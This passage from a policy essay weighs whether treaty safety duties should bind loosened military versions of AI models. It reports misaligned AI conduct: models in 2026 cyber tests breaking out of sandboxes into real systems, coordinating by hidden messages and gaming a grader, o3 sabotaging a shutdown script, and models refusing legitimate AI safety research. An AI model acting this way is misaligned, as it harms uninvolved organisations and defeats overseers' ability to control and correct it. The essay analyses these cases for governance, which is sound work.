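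Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage from narrow training varied across questions, and that a model's internal activity before the training could be used to predict some of the pattern afterwards. Studying the base model could therefore help inspectors judge the risk in advance, but they would still need to test the final version, because scores after training usually differed from those before it.

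The starting model also affects how much this kind of training changes reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues tested two open models that outside researchers had trained in similar ways to cheat on coding tests. On one point of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model.

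### Why military training may be different

A defence ministry does not want a model that secretly writes bad code or gives reckless advice. The training examples for its model would mostly show an assistant doing what a legitimate user asked, such as summarising a secret document accurately, so the model would have no deception to generalise from.

Two of Betley and colleagues' controls support this distinction. In one, they kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user openly asked for it for a computer security class. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. The model had trained on nearly the same code, but the assistant was now helping the user rather than harming them. In the other, they trained a model to comply with harmful requests, which is closer to what loosening does. It accepted many more of those requests but rarely gave misaligned answers to the open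 questions. This evidence suggests that a model can learn to refuse less without learning to be malicious.

I would not put much weight on two controls with a 2024 model if a classified network were at stake, and neither should a treaty negotiator. The lawful purpose may also be less clear in military data than in the security class example. Many requests about finding targets, deceiving an enemy and breaking into networks look harmful unless each example makes its lawful purpose clear. If the company removes that context, perhaps because it is classified, the remaining data could look more like the data in the original experiment. This is speculation, since the experiments described above used code and civilian advice, not military data. Højmark and colleagues' review of earlier work provides some related evidence. In that work, telling a model during training that a behaviour was wanted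 partly prevented it from spreading into general misconduct, but did not always do so.

The way a company scores military tasks also matters. If the grader rewards finishing the mission and never checks whether the model stayed within its permissions, using only lawful tasks will not stop the model from pursuing what the grader rewards, as o3 did.

### How often models refuse military questions

Published measurements of how often models refuse military questions range from under 2% to 98%, mostly because researchers chose very different questions. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest rates. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models and so has an interest in finding that ordinary ones refuse too much. US Army veterans wrote 221 realistic, legitimate questions for the study,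 chosen because a model was likely to refuse them.

Among 31 public models, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite refused most often, at 98.2%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused 95.2%. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, answered the most questions, at 66.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the parent of the Claude Gov model that Anthropic described in February, answered 46.6% and refused 33.5%. It returned nothing for another 12.8%, which the researchers attribute to filters outside the model. If a ministry had those filters switched off, it might get answers to some of the 12.8%, but it would need the model's weights changed to get answers to the 33.5%.

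Refusals are much rarer on broader sets of questions. In *WARBENCH* (2026), a test of military decision-making, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8.1% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 10.3% and GPT-5.4 Pro 18.4%. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), which tests knowledge of military law and doctrine, found only a few refusals; Qwen 3 Next 80B, for example, refused nine questions, or 1.7%. But the refusals tended to fall on questions where an answer mattered most, such as when soldiers may open fire or how they must treat detainees, so a model that rarely refuses can still cause a commander real problems.

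A high refusal rate isn't good evidence of safety either. *WARBENCH* found no clear connection between how often a model refuses and how well it follows the law of war when it does answer. *WARBENCH* suggests that refusals mostly reflect training priorities and crude keyword filtering. The results concern unlawful advice, which is a matter of misuse or error, so they don't show whether a model that refuses less is harder to control.

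### What else changes when refusals go down

FitzGerald and colleagues also changed the weights of their own 20-billion-parameter military model, which they had built from an open OpenAI model, so that it refused less. They made many versions, from barely to heavily altered, and tested each on military and general tasks. The table gives results for the original and three altered versions. The last three columns show changes relative to the original model's scores.

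| Share of the veterans' questions answered | Average on military tasks | Average on general tasks | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0% (original) | – | – | – |
| 69.5% | −2.0% | −2.3% | −13.0% |
| 88.2% | −7.1% | −3.8% | −15.8% |
| 93.1% | −14.3% | −5.6% | −17.3% |

The first large drop in refusals reduced performance only slightly on most tasks, but further drops reduced it much more. The exception was TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions based on popular misconceptions, on which the altered models did clearly worse even when their other losses were small. That does not make them deceptive, because a wrong answer about a common myth is usually just a mistake. The researchers read cases in which an altered model failed and the original succeeded, and found no major pattern. The altered model's reasoning was wrong more often.

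So engineers cannot remove refusals without changing other things about the model, at least with the technique these researchers used. Ordinary further training, which Anthropic used for Claude Gov, may have different side effects. The team did not test whether any version evaded oversight or resisted correction, so its results cannot settle which of the three possibilities is correct. They are, however, evidence against the assumption that a loosened model is otherwise unchanged.

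FitzGerald and colleagues conclude that militaries should eventually have models built for them from scratch, and that these models should keep the safety behaviours that do not interfere with a mission. If that happens, tests of a civilian model would be much less informative about the military one, because the two would share far less training.

### Could fewer refusals give people more control?

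A refusal can itself be a small loss of control. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) tested whether several models would sabotage AI research. An automatic judge flagged a few cases, but human reviewers found they were all false alarms. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with the research at all. An official who cannot get a model's help to test its successor has less control over the model than they would like, and training away that kind of refusal would help.

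However, a model that refuses less can become more obedient to its users but harder to control for whoever set it up. When Anthropic tests a new model, it also makes a version that rarely refuses, to measure the worst that a thief or a determined misuser could do. In February, Anthropic reported that such a version of Claude Opus 4.6 rarely refused users even when it had been instructed to refuse in its system prompt, the standing instructions from whoever set it up. A ministry using such a model could not rely on instructions alone to stop junior staff from asking about certain subjects.

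Anthropic also found that this version scored modestly higher for self-preservation, deception and sabotage-related intent, though its scores stayed within the very low range of other recent Claude models. It cooperated significantly more when the system prompt said it had already copied its own weights out of the company's control. It was also much more lenient in judging how other models had responded to harmful requests, which would matter to a ministry that used one loosened model to monitor another. Anthropic saw no clear case of the model trying to sabotage its tests and called the results "mild causes for concern".

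This is some evidence that loosening a model makes it slightly harder to control, at least when a company removes nearly all of its refusals. It is weak evidence about government versions, which may keep most of their refusals.

### Has anyone compared a government version with its civilian sibling?

The only public comparison is a brief one in the same February report, where Anthropic describes an automated audit of the Claude Gov model based on Sonnet 4.5. Claude Gov cooperated significantly more often with tasks that would normally count as misuse, in some cases going further than Anthropic had intended. Anthropic saw "little or no changes" on measures of deception and sabotage, and concluded that there was no reason for specific concern about sabotage.

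That is roughly what one would expect if refusals and loss-of-control tendencies were mostly separate. I find it the most relevant result available, and it favours the view that light loosening leaves those tendencies roughly unchanged. But Anthropic was testing its own model, and did so lightly. For the published assessment, it relied only on automated tests of behaviour because it expected most of its earlier findings about Sonnet 4.5 to carry over. It also used a simpler set-up and different comparison models from those in its main assessments, and redacted some of the text to protect its intellectual property.

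Claude Gov remarked less often than Sonnet 4.5 that it might be in a test, which makes the other results harder to interpret. Anthropic thinks these remarks are rarer because the model refuses less, since models often mention testing when they refuse. It expects that the similarly loosened Opus still recognises tests about as often as before but doesn't mention it. If so, testers have lost a useful warning that the model may be behaving well because it thinks it is being tested.

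The report also contains no rates or run counts for Claude Gov, and small changes in rare behaviour are hard to detect. Suppose the civilian version misbehaved in 0.8% of runs and the government version in 1.6%. Testers would need about 2,900 independent runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With a few hundred runs, they could easily miss a doubling and report "little or no change".

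In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as ai.rud.is notes. The rating covers all the company's models, so the change is not evidence that Claude Gov has got worse, but it is a reason not to treat the February result as permanent. No outside laboratory appears to have published a test comparing Claude Gov with its civilian counterpart, and no comparison appears to be public for the versions that OpenAI, Google and xAI supply.

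## Why should the duties stay with the weights?

Supporters of a weights rule do not have to show that loosening makes a model harder to control. Their argument starts from what the civilian and government versions share, so it would survive even if the extra training changed nothing except refusals. It has four steps:

1. Some dangerous abilities, and some tendencies to use them against people's intentions, are properties of a model's weights.
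2. A copy on a classified network has them too, because it has the same weights or weights derived from them.
3. If people lost control of that copy, the harm would not stop at the ministry using it or at the country's border.
4. A duty meant to prevent such harm therefore loses its point if defence copies are exempt.

If all four steps are right, duties to prevent loss of control should bind every copy, whoever runs it. But most of the steps are slightly overstated, and once they are corrected, the argument supports fewer duties.

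### What travels with a copy

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest international account of loss of control. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The report uses the term for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This is narrower than a definition that covers any model people cannot readily stop. For example, it would not count as loss of control if a model disabled its shutdown command and an engineer cut the power an hour later.

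They name three conditions for such an outcome. The model must have certain abilities, such as hiding its actions from monitors, carrying out long plans and evading attempts to stop it. It must tend to use them in harmful ways. And somebody must deploy it where it has the opportunity, which depends on how important the connected systems are, what the model can reach and what it has permission to do.

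The abilities and the tendency come mainly from the weights, so a ministry that receives the weights receives both. The opportunity depends on the ministry. A treaty that covered only the weights would therefore miss this third condition, and a ministry might argue that it has removed the opportunity by isolating its network.

The step from the original to the copy is the safest of the four. It is in doubt only if the company has retrained the model, and then tests can show which tendencies remain.

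### The break-ins of mid-2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems, on machines it had tried to cut off from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got round the controls and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An unreleased research model did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest public model, also copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

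OpenAI had reduced both models' refusals of cyber requests for the test, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026). The models also ran without many of the safeguards on the public service. This is the closest public parallel to Version G.

The models were trying to cheat. They found ways to leave messages for one another, and 93% of the tasks they discussed came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Many already had the right answer, but they had read that the grader would also check how they found it, so they went on attacking Hugging Face for days. OpenAI's actual grader didn't check this. The behaviour resembles the reward-seeking that researchers measured in o3, except that here it harmed another company.

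OpenAI traced part of the behaviour to training. During a run that contributed to the research model, agents probed forbidden parts of their environment and sent one another unauthorised messages increasingly often. Anyone who received a copy of the resulting weights would probably get the same behaviour. OpenAI's responses included quarantining the research model's weights.

The setup around the models also mattered a great deal. OpenAI later measured how often models attack the systems around them in this kind of test, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. It also concluded that its current monitoring, if it had been running, would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

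So a tendency is a property of the weights only in the sense that they determine how the model would behave in each of many settings, much as salt is soluble even in a dry jar. What the model actually does also depends on the setting. A ministry that takes a copy of the weights gets all of these tendencies, including how the model would behave in settings that nobody has tried. The hundredfold reduction applies to ChatGPT's set-up, and there is no public evidence on whether any classified set-up matches it.

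Anthropic's cases were milder. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The models had their normal safety training but not the usual filters and monitoring. Anthropic had wrongly told them that they had no internet access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment. Most of the time, the models treated the real systems as part of the exercise.

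The three models behaved differently once they had evidence that the targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, carried on. Claude Mythos 5 noted that publishing its attack on the real internet would be wrong, but then concluded again that everything was simulated. The newest, an internal research model, stopped. Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It saw no model pursuing a goal of its own, and believes the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the attacks.

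That is a fair reading of most of the runs, though a faulty set-up does not fully explain why Opus 4.7 continued. This reading is also less reassuring for a defence customer than for the public, because a military model used for cyber operations may well be told to break into systems, and it could be just as wrong about which targets are allowed.

On 4 August OpenAI (2026) reported two more incidents in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, one at Irregular and one at Britain's AISI. AISI counted 19 events in which models went beyond the limits of its test. GPT-5.6 Sol caused two of them, and another company's models caused the rest. OpenAI stressed that the testers had used reduced safeguards that did not reflect ordinary deployment. That distinction is much less reassuring for a customer whose ordinary deployment has reduced safeguards.

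None of these incidents was loss of control in the sense Bengio and colleagues use. OpenAI's staff began stopping the test runs on the day an alert drew their attention to them, and AISI contained its incident within about an hour of detecting it. None of the companies described a copy on a classified network. Vivian Dong, of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which helped The Intercept sue for the contracts, told the news site that the "same technology" that had been hacking websites was now informing the Pentagon's decisions. Dong is right that the models come from the same companies, but only tests of the Pentagon's versions could establish whether they share the behaviour.

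### Would the harm stay inside the ministry?

The break-ins do show that harm can reach people who have nothing to do with the model's user. In one of Anthropic's cases, a model published harmful software on a public site, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security company that the model had not targeted. Two of the three affected organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them. No technical limit confined the models to targets in one country.

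Even so, the damage was limited, and many failures would stay local. If a model on an offline computer garbles a report, only the ministry suffers. The claim that harm would cross borders holds for a capable model with outside connections and broad permissions. Some defence work fits that description. For example, Anthropic's policy for Claude Gov allows offensive cyber operations, which involve other people's networks, often in other countries.

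Bengio and colleagues judged in February that AI systems showed early signs of the abilities relevant to loss of control but could not yet operate independently for as long as it would require. That judgement is now partly out of date. In July, OpenAI's agents pooled their work across separate runs for days and combined several previously unknown security flaws. They did not show that they could survive a determined effort to shut them down, an ability that Bengio and colleagues also considered essential.

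### What an exemption would cost

A duty can still be useful when one class of copies is exempt, just as speed limits save lives even though ambulances may break them. But ambulances are few, have trained drivers and use sirens to warn others. Exempt defence copies might be many and would often have fewer safeguards than civilian ones, and other countries would not know where they were or what they were doing. A government could also move risky work into its defence ministry because the treaty did not apply there.

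An exemption from incident reporting could be particularly damaging, because one company's disclosure can lead another to find its own incidents. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for three months. OpenAI disclosed its own break-in on 21 July. That disclosure led Anthropic to begin a review on 23 July, and it found all three of its incidents the next day. If OpenAI's incident had involved an exempt copy on a military network, and the ministry had kept it secret, Anthropic might not have looked. Evidence of a fault in a family of models that millions of people use would also have been classified.

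A weaker version of the fourth step is therefore easier to defend. Exempting defence copies would weaken a duty more than their share of all copies suggests, because these copies are more likely to have high permissions and few live safeguards, and because outsiders would learn least about them.

### A draft treaty that covers armies

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute take the argument further than anyone else discussed here. Their draft agreement is meant to prevent superintelligence, which they define as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The draft states that such a system would threaten every party, wherever on Earth it was built. If so, it makes no difference whether a company or an air force builds it.

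The draft therefore contains no general military exemption. Each state promises neither to conduct forbidden training runs nor to permit them. Carve-outs depend on the activity, not on who carries it out. The examples are safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and the head of the treaty's technical body must first judge the activity safe. An earlier public version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, also required a two-thirds vote of the governing council for each carve-out and barred states from developing or deploying superintelligence "by any means".

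Scher and colleagues expect that armies and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring of their data centres. Their draft therefore allows more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites, but it still requires someone to verify that the chips are not doing forbidden work. They acknowledge that other parties might see this difference in treatment as unfair.

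The voting rules also have a weakness. A short-notice inspection of a suspected site needs the agreement of every member of the executive council, and the first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own military bases. The earlier version required only a majority of a 15-member council. Under the newer one, the two governments would have to rely largely on spying and whistleblowers to check each other's armed forces, and Scher and colleagues accept that spies may fail to detect work inside military facilities.

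The draft also deals mainly with training. It leaves existing models in use, and the training run that turns a permitted base model into Version G could be small enough to need no approval. Scher and colleagues defend this by saying that, when they wrote in 2025, merely running existing models did not seem dangerous enough to stop. They add that once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments must control its use as well as its training, and that checking use is much harder. Controlling use in this way would amount to a weights rule for the most dangerous models. Bengio and colleagues, by contrast, recommend no particular policy.

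### If somebody steals the government version

A context rule depends on a copy staying in its context. A thief who takes the file also gets Version G's greater willingness to answer, because that is in the weights, but leaves behind the ministry's trained staff, supervision, closed network and live safeguards.

The theft is also permanent. Scher and colleagues concede that once a developer openly releases a model's weights, nobody can realistically stop people from using them, and the same must be true of a stolen file that spreads. Unauthorised use of a model on its maker's servers is a smaller problem, because the company can close the account. For example, a contractor's employee gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model and shared it with colleagues, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*.

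One badly guarded copy can undo much of the effort spent on the others. Suppose that five copies of a model exist and that each has an independent 2% chance of theft in a year. The chance that thieves get at least one is

1 − 0.98<sup>5</sup> ≈ 10%.

If an exemption lets protection slip at one site, so that its risk rises to 10%, the total becomes

1 − (0.98<sup>4</sup> × 0.90) ≈ 17%.

The figures are invented. A defence ministry may well guard its copy better than the company does. If so, the duty would add little to the ministry's work, because it would already comply.

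Loosening a model adds less to the danger of theft than it might seem. Somebody who stole Version C could train away most of its refusals, as EdgeRunner's researchers did with a small model, with a modest loss in performance. Stealing Version G would save the thief that work, and its refusals have probably been loosened more skilfully than an amateur could manage. The risk of theft is therefore a strong reason to guard the government version at least as closely as the civilian one, but only a weak reason to forbid the loosening.

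The reasoning also fails where the weights are already public. If a ministry adapts a model that anyone can download, guarding the adapted copy protects only the ministry's changes, though testing and reporting would still be useful.

### Which duties the argument supports

Three kinds of duty follow fairly directly from the argument. The clearest is testing for dangerous tendencies, because these come with the weights and people cannot find them by reading the file. The second is protecting the weights, because they could be stolen. The third is reporting serious incidents, because the copies come from the same original, so a fault in one is a reason to examine the rest. It is harder to say who would carry out these duties on a classified network.

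The argument does not support a treaty rule that every copy must refuse whatever a public chatbot refuses, because most refusals guard against misuse by strangers rather than loss of control. In the break-ins, Anthropic's models had kept their safety training and still entered other organisations' systems, because the task they had accepted was a legitimate exercise. Restoring every civilian refusal would not reliably have stopped them. Clear limits on the task, working monitors and tests of how a model behaves when it meets a real target would have been more useful.

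Some refusals do matter for keeping a model under control. A treaty could reasonably require any version to refuse to disable its own monitoring or to copy itself without permission, and a ministry would lose little by keeping that behaviour. If a company's retraining removed these refusals along with the others, the tests should reveal the loss.

### If nobody agrees on the odds

Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is, so a critic could accept all of this and still say that the risk is too small to justify a treaty duty. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts consider loss of control implausible, while others think that even human extinction is a credible outcome. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, assuming AI outperforms people at every task. *The 2026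 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists assessing loss-of-control risk as a research priority, which suggests that nobody can yet do it reliably.

How much the disagreement matters depends on the price of the duty. Let *p* be the yearly chance of a disaster, *f* the fraction of that chance that a duty removes, *H* the harm and *c* the yearly cost. The duty is worthwhile if

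*p* × *f* × *H* > *c*.

Suppose that testing and reporting for defence copies cost $20 million a year and cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by a tenth. These duties would pay for themselves if *p*, the chance of the disaster, is above 1 in 5,000. Someone who puts the chance at 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000 should therefore support them, but someone who puts it at 1 in a million should not. Cheap duties can win support from people who disagree widely about the risk, though not from everyone. A ban on defence versions would cost far more, so it would need much more agreement.

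A sceptic about AI catastrophe may still want some of the same duties. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that AI companies' risk forecasts have offered little evidence and tend to emphasise "speculative" existential risks that serve the companies' interests. But she wants independent assessments rather than the companies' own claims, and she cited the break-ins as a reason to doubt that the companies are fit to help design safeguards. Somebody with her views could therefore support outside testing of the Pentagon's models.

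### Harmless copies of a dangerous model

A weights rule would also cover copies that pose almost no danger. A ministry might use Version G on an offline computer to draft letters about pensions, and applying treaty duties to that copy seems excessive.

The burden need not be large, because some duties on weights do not grow with the number of copies. If a company has tested a set of weights properly, the results apply to every identical copy, and the pensions office does not need to repeat the work. A retrained version needs new tests, but only once. The duties that remain for each copy are mainly to guard the file and report serious incidents, which should be rare in an office that drafts letters.

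The pensions office's copy is also harmless only because of where it is. Somebody could move the file to a machine with internet access in an afternoon without changing the weights. If the treaty had released that copy from its security duty, the copy would lack protection when it was needed.

The objection is much stronger against duties that apply to a running system. An offline machine that produces pension letters does not need a biological weapons classifier, or the same round-the-clock monitoring as an agent that attacks foreign networks. Drafters could handle such cases as Scher and colleagues do, by exempting any activity shown to be safe. A ministry could then get an exemption for its pension letters without getting one for its cyber operations.

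## Why might the deployment context decide what counts as safe?

Version G is harmless when it drafts pension letters on an offline computer but may be dangerous when it attacks foreign networks, even though the weights are identical. Safety engineers, who have worked on spacecraft, weapons, aircraft and chemical plants since about 1950, generally ask whether a whole system is safe in use rather than whether one component is. On their view, a treaty that attaches safety duties to a file of weights may be regulating the wrong thing.

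### A hazard belongs to a whole system

Engineers define a hazard as a state of a system that can lead to an unacceptable loss. *Safety-III* (Leveson, 2026) gives the example of a gun that is safe to fire in an empty desert, pointed away from oneself, but unsafe to fire in a crowded shopping mall, even though it works equally well in both places. A perfectly reliable component can therefore still be part of an unsafe system.

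The best-known software example is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that killed patients with overdoses in the 1980s. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) points out that another machine, the Therac-20, had the same software error that contributed to the deaths in Tyler, Texas. But the Therac-20 also had hardware interlocks, physical devices that stop a machine from entering a dangerous state, which limited the harm the error could do. The paper concludes that safety is a quality of the system, not of the software.

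A ministry with good interlocks of its own could likewise tolerate some faults in a model. But the Therac-20 and the Therac-25 had the same error, and finding it in the Therac-20, where it did little damage, would have been a strong reason to check the Therac-25.

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, contrast this tradition with how AI companies test their models. The companies mostly look at what a model can do in general, while traditional engineers study a product where people will use it. For example, a humanoid robot in a care home works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers would limit its force. In a factory, the people at risk are mainly maintenance staff, who need a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they go near it.

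Engineers sometimes assess a part on its own. The car industry calls a part assessed this way a "safety element out of context". McDermid and colleagues have found this difficult, because somebody has to work through every way a customer might use the part. One of them advised on a flat electric motor that a manufacturer could fit to every wheel, only to the rear axle, or in several other arrangements. Covering all of these was harder than analysing one actual car.

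A model has far more possible uses than a motor, so no test of its weights can show that every use is safe. But a test can still reveal a fault that matters in many uses, which is enough to justify testing every copy.

### What the model doesn't know about its user

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied the systems view to AI in a 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*. Their main example is a phishing email, which tricks the reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may say only that a deadline is near and the reader should click. The harmful part is the page behind the link, which the model has no access to when it writes the email. A developer who wanted a model that could never help with phishing would have to stop it writing emails at all. Biology poses the same problem, because most of what a bioterrorist would ask also comes up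 in legitimate research.

On this account, a refusal is a guess about the user based on very little information. A defence ministry has much of the missing information, such as the user's job and what their commander has authorised. That is a good reason to let Version G refuse less than Version C.

Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences to sit outside the model, but they would still require anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. A ministry that runs its own copy is a host, so it would have to meet those standards too.

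### Does the argument extend to loss of control?

The essay is mainly about misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument also applies, but "less strongly", to accidents and to reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who writes about AI governance, argued in a May 2024 reply, *AI Safety Is Sometimes a Model Property*, that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or deployment around it, and that blanket statements for either side are unhelpful. A split rule rests on much the same idea, although drafters would still have to work out which measures belong where.

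Context matters for loss of control too. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) describes an experiment by Palisade Research, a group that tests AI models. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it sabotaged the script in only 7. Adding one sentence cut the sabotage by about nine-tenths without any change to the weights, but did not eliminate it. A ministry would want to know both numbers before writing its own instructions.

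Google DeepMind's attempt to show that a model could not scheme, meaning pursue hidden aims against its developers' wishes, also depended on the deployment context. DeepMind wrote a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers could not tell whether the case covered only the language model or also its tools, memory and guardrails. DeepMind had specified "internal deployment" but gave few details about which teams would use the model, for what, or under what oversight.

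If reviewers need those details to judge whether a company's own model can scheme, they need them for a classified copy as well. A ministry could also change the answer without retraining the model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists prompts, connected data, tools and working routines among the things that strongly shape a model's behaviour. If a ministry gives Version G access to a new weapons database, the risk may rise even though the weights stay the same. A treaty that required new tests only for new weights would miss this added risk.

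### A refusal can be a failure

When engineers look for hazards, they consider what a system fails to do when people need it, as well as what it does when it should not. An unnecessary refusal is a failure of the first kind. If a medic asks how to treat a soldier exposed to nerve agent and the model refuses to answer, the soldier may die as a result.

A milder case came up in Anthropic's lawsuit. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts. The account of the incident in the order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California does not describe those prompts, but a public health agency has obvious reasons to ask about dangerous germs. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model suitable for the agency's mission and expertise. The government's lawyers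 repeatedly brought up the incident, but Judge Lin found no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the solution or thought Anthropic had been malicious or negligent.

The incident is decent evidence for relaxing refusals when a known user has a legitimate job to do, but not for a defence exemption, because the CDC is a civilian agency. If refusals had been relaxed only for defence ministries, its scientists would still have had the public version. A rule based on the user's work would have covered both them and the army medic.

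### What a ministry can put in place of civilian protections

Defenders of a context rule think a defence ministry has good substitutes for the protections on a public chatbot. It vets its staff, can prosecute them, and tests equipment before fielding it. Officers answer for what their units do, and the law of armed conflict limits whom and what they may attack, whatever software they use.

Vetting helps, but the group of vetted users can be very large. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that the Pentagon built GenAI.mil for its 3 million personnel. If one in 100,000 of them wanted to do serious harm, a rate invented for illustration, that would be 30 people. Far fewer people have access to classified networks, but a ministry would still need to watch for misuse.

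Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026) calls the need for human involvement one of the few widely shared principles for military AI. Human command works best for visible decisions, such as whether to strike a target, because a commander cannot countermand something that a model has hidden. The law of armed conflict has a similar limit, since it mainly governs how people fight and offers little guidance on a model that disables its own monitor in peacetime.

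A defence ministry's tests can be better than a company's in one respect, because the ministry knows its own tasks. In the American case, Lin reports that evaluators give each new Claude model prompts that imitate real work and compare the answers with model baselines and human responses. Lin does not mention tests of whether the models resist correction. The Pentagon's board for removing "blockers" can also waive tests that no statute requires. A context rule that relied on military tests would therefore need some assurance that the tests had taken place.

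The substitutes also need to fail independently. Suppose that a ministry has three checks and each misses one dangerous action in ten. If their failures are unrelated, all three miss the same action

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

of the time, or once in a thousand. Now suppose that two of the checks are copies of Version G and always miss the same things. They count as only one check, and the rate rises to once in a hundred. Engineers call this a common mode failure. McDermid and colleagues see it as a serious weakness in plans to have AI guard AI, unless the guard is a different model with different training data.

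### Reasons to be stricter with military models

If safety depends on context, the military context may call for more protection than the civilian one, because a wrong answer about which building to bomb can kill people rather than just inconvenience them, as a wrong answer about a restaurant would.

*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that commercial models may never be as secure as military systems need to be. Developers train them on huge amounts of web text, where an adversary can plant examples that cause hidden behaviour. The people who label data and score answers could also introduce faults, deliberately or not. Military engineers normally insist on traceability, a record of where every part of a system came from, and commercial AI companies cannot supply one. The paper cites Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, then the US Navy's chief information officer, who said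 that commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases". Its remedy might be to keep military AI entirely separate from commercial models.

In a later paper, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) object to testing a model for safety "in general". Aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and have no certificate for a generic vehicle. Similarly, good scores on puzzles and broad benchmarks do not show that a model is fit to identify targets.

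They also want AI to meet the numerical standards that engineers already use. Safety Integrity Levels, for instance, rate a protective function by how often it fails when a dangerous situation arises:

| Level | Failures per demand |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 1–10% |
| 2 | 0.1–1% |
| 3 | 0.01–0.1% |
| 4 (highest) | 0.001–0.01% |

Even GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical weapons safeguards, which failed in 1.4% of Gray Swan's single attempts, would be at the lowest level. The comparison is rough because the levels were not designed for attackers who can keep trying, but the gap is large.

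Khlaaf and Myers West are less convincing when they treat worries about models that undermine their own safety measures as speculative, because the break-ins of July 2026 have made that view outdated. Their point about context is still sound, and it applies to loss of control as much as to bad targeting.

Battlefields also differ from test sites. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that AI performance can fall sharply in unfamiliar conditions. A system that learned to recognise vehicles in forests may misidentify them in a desert. Engineers can make this worse by repeatedly adjusting a system to do well at one test site. An enemy will also try to create conditions that nobody tested.

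Anthropic used an argument of this kind against the Pentagon. In emails to Under Secretary Emil Michael between December 2025 and March 2026, Amodei wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. In January he said that the company based its proposed limits on its knowledge of how "these particular models behave", not on a wish to second-guess the military. This argument concerns one model in one use, so it would no longer apply if a later model proved reliable enough. Anthropic still allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations.

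Anthropic had reasons besides reliability. It also told the court that dropping its limits would contradict its values, and it argued against mass surveillance of Americans partly on the grounds that the law had not caught up with AI. That objection would still apply to a perfectly reliable model, perhaps with more force. The reliability claim is plausible, but Lin's account includes no test results to support it, and the Pentagon would have been right to ask for them.

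A defence carve-out fits the systems view of safety badly. Engineers who take that view would ask what the model will do, what it connects to, who can stop it and what evidence supports each answer, while a carve-out depends only on whether the customer is a defence ministry. The systems view gives a good reason to let a ministry meet a duty in its own way, for example with a safety case for each serious use, but not to exempt it from the duty.

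### Who should set limits on military use?

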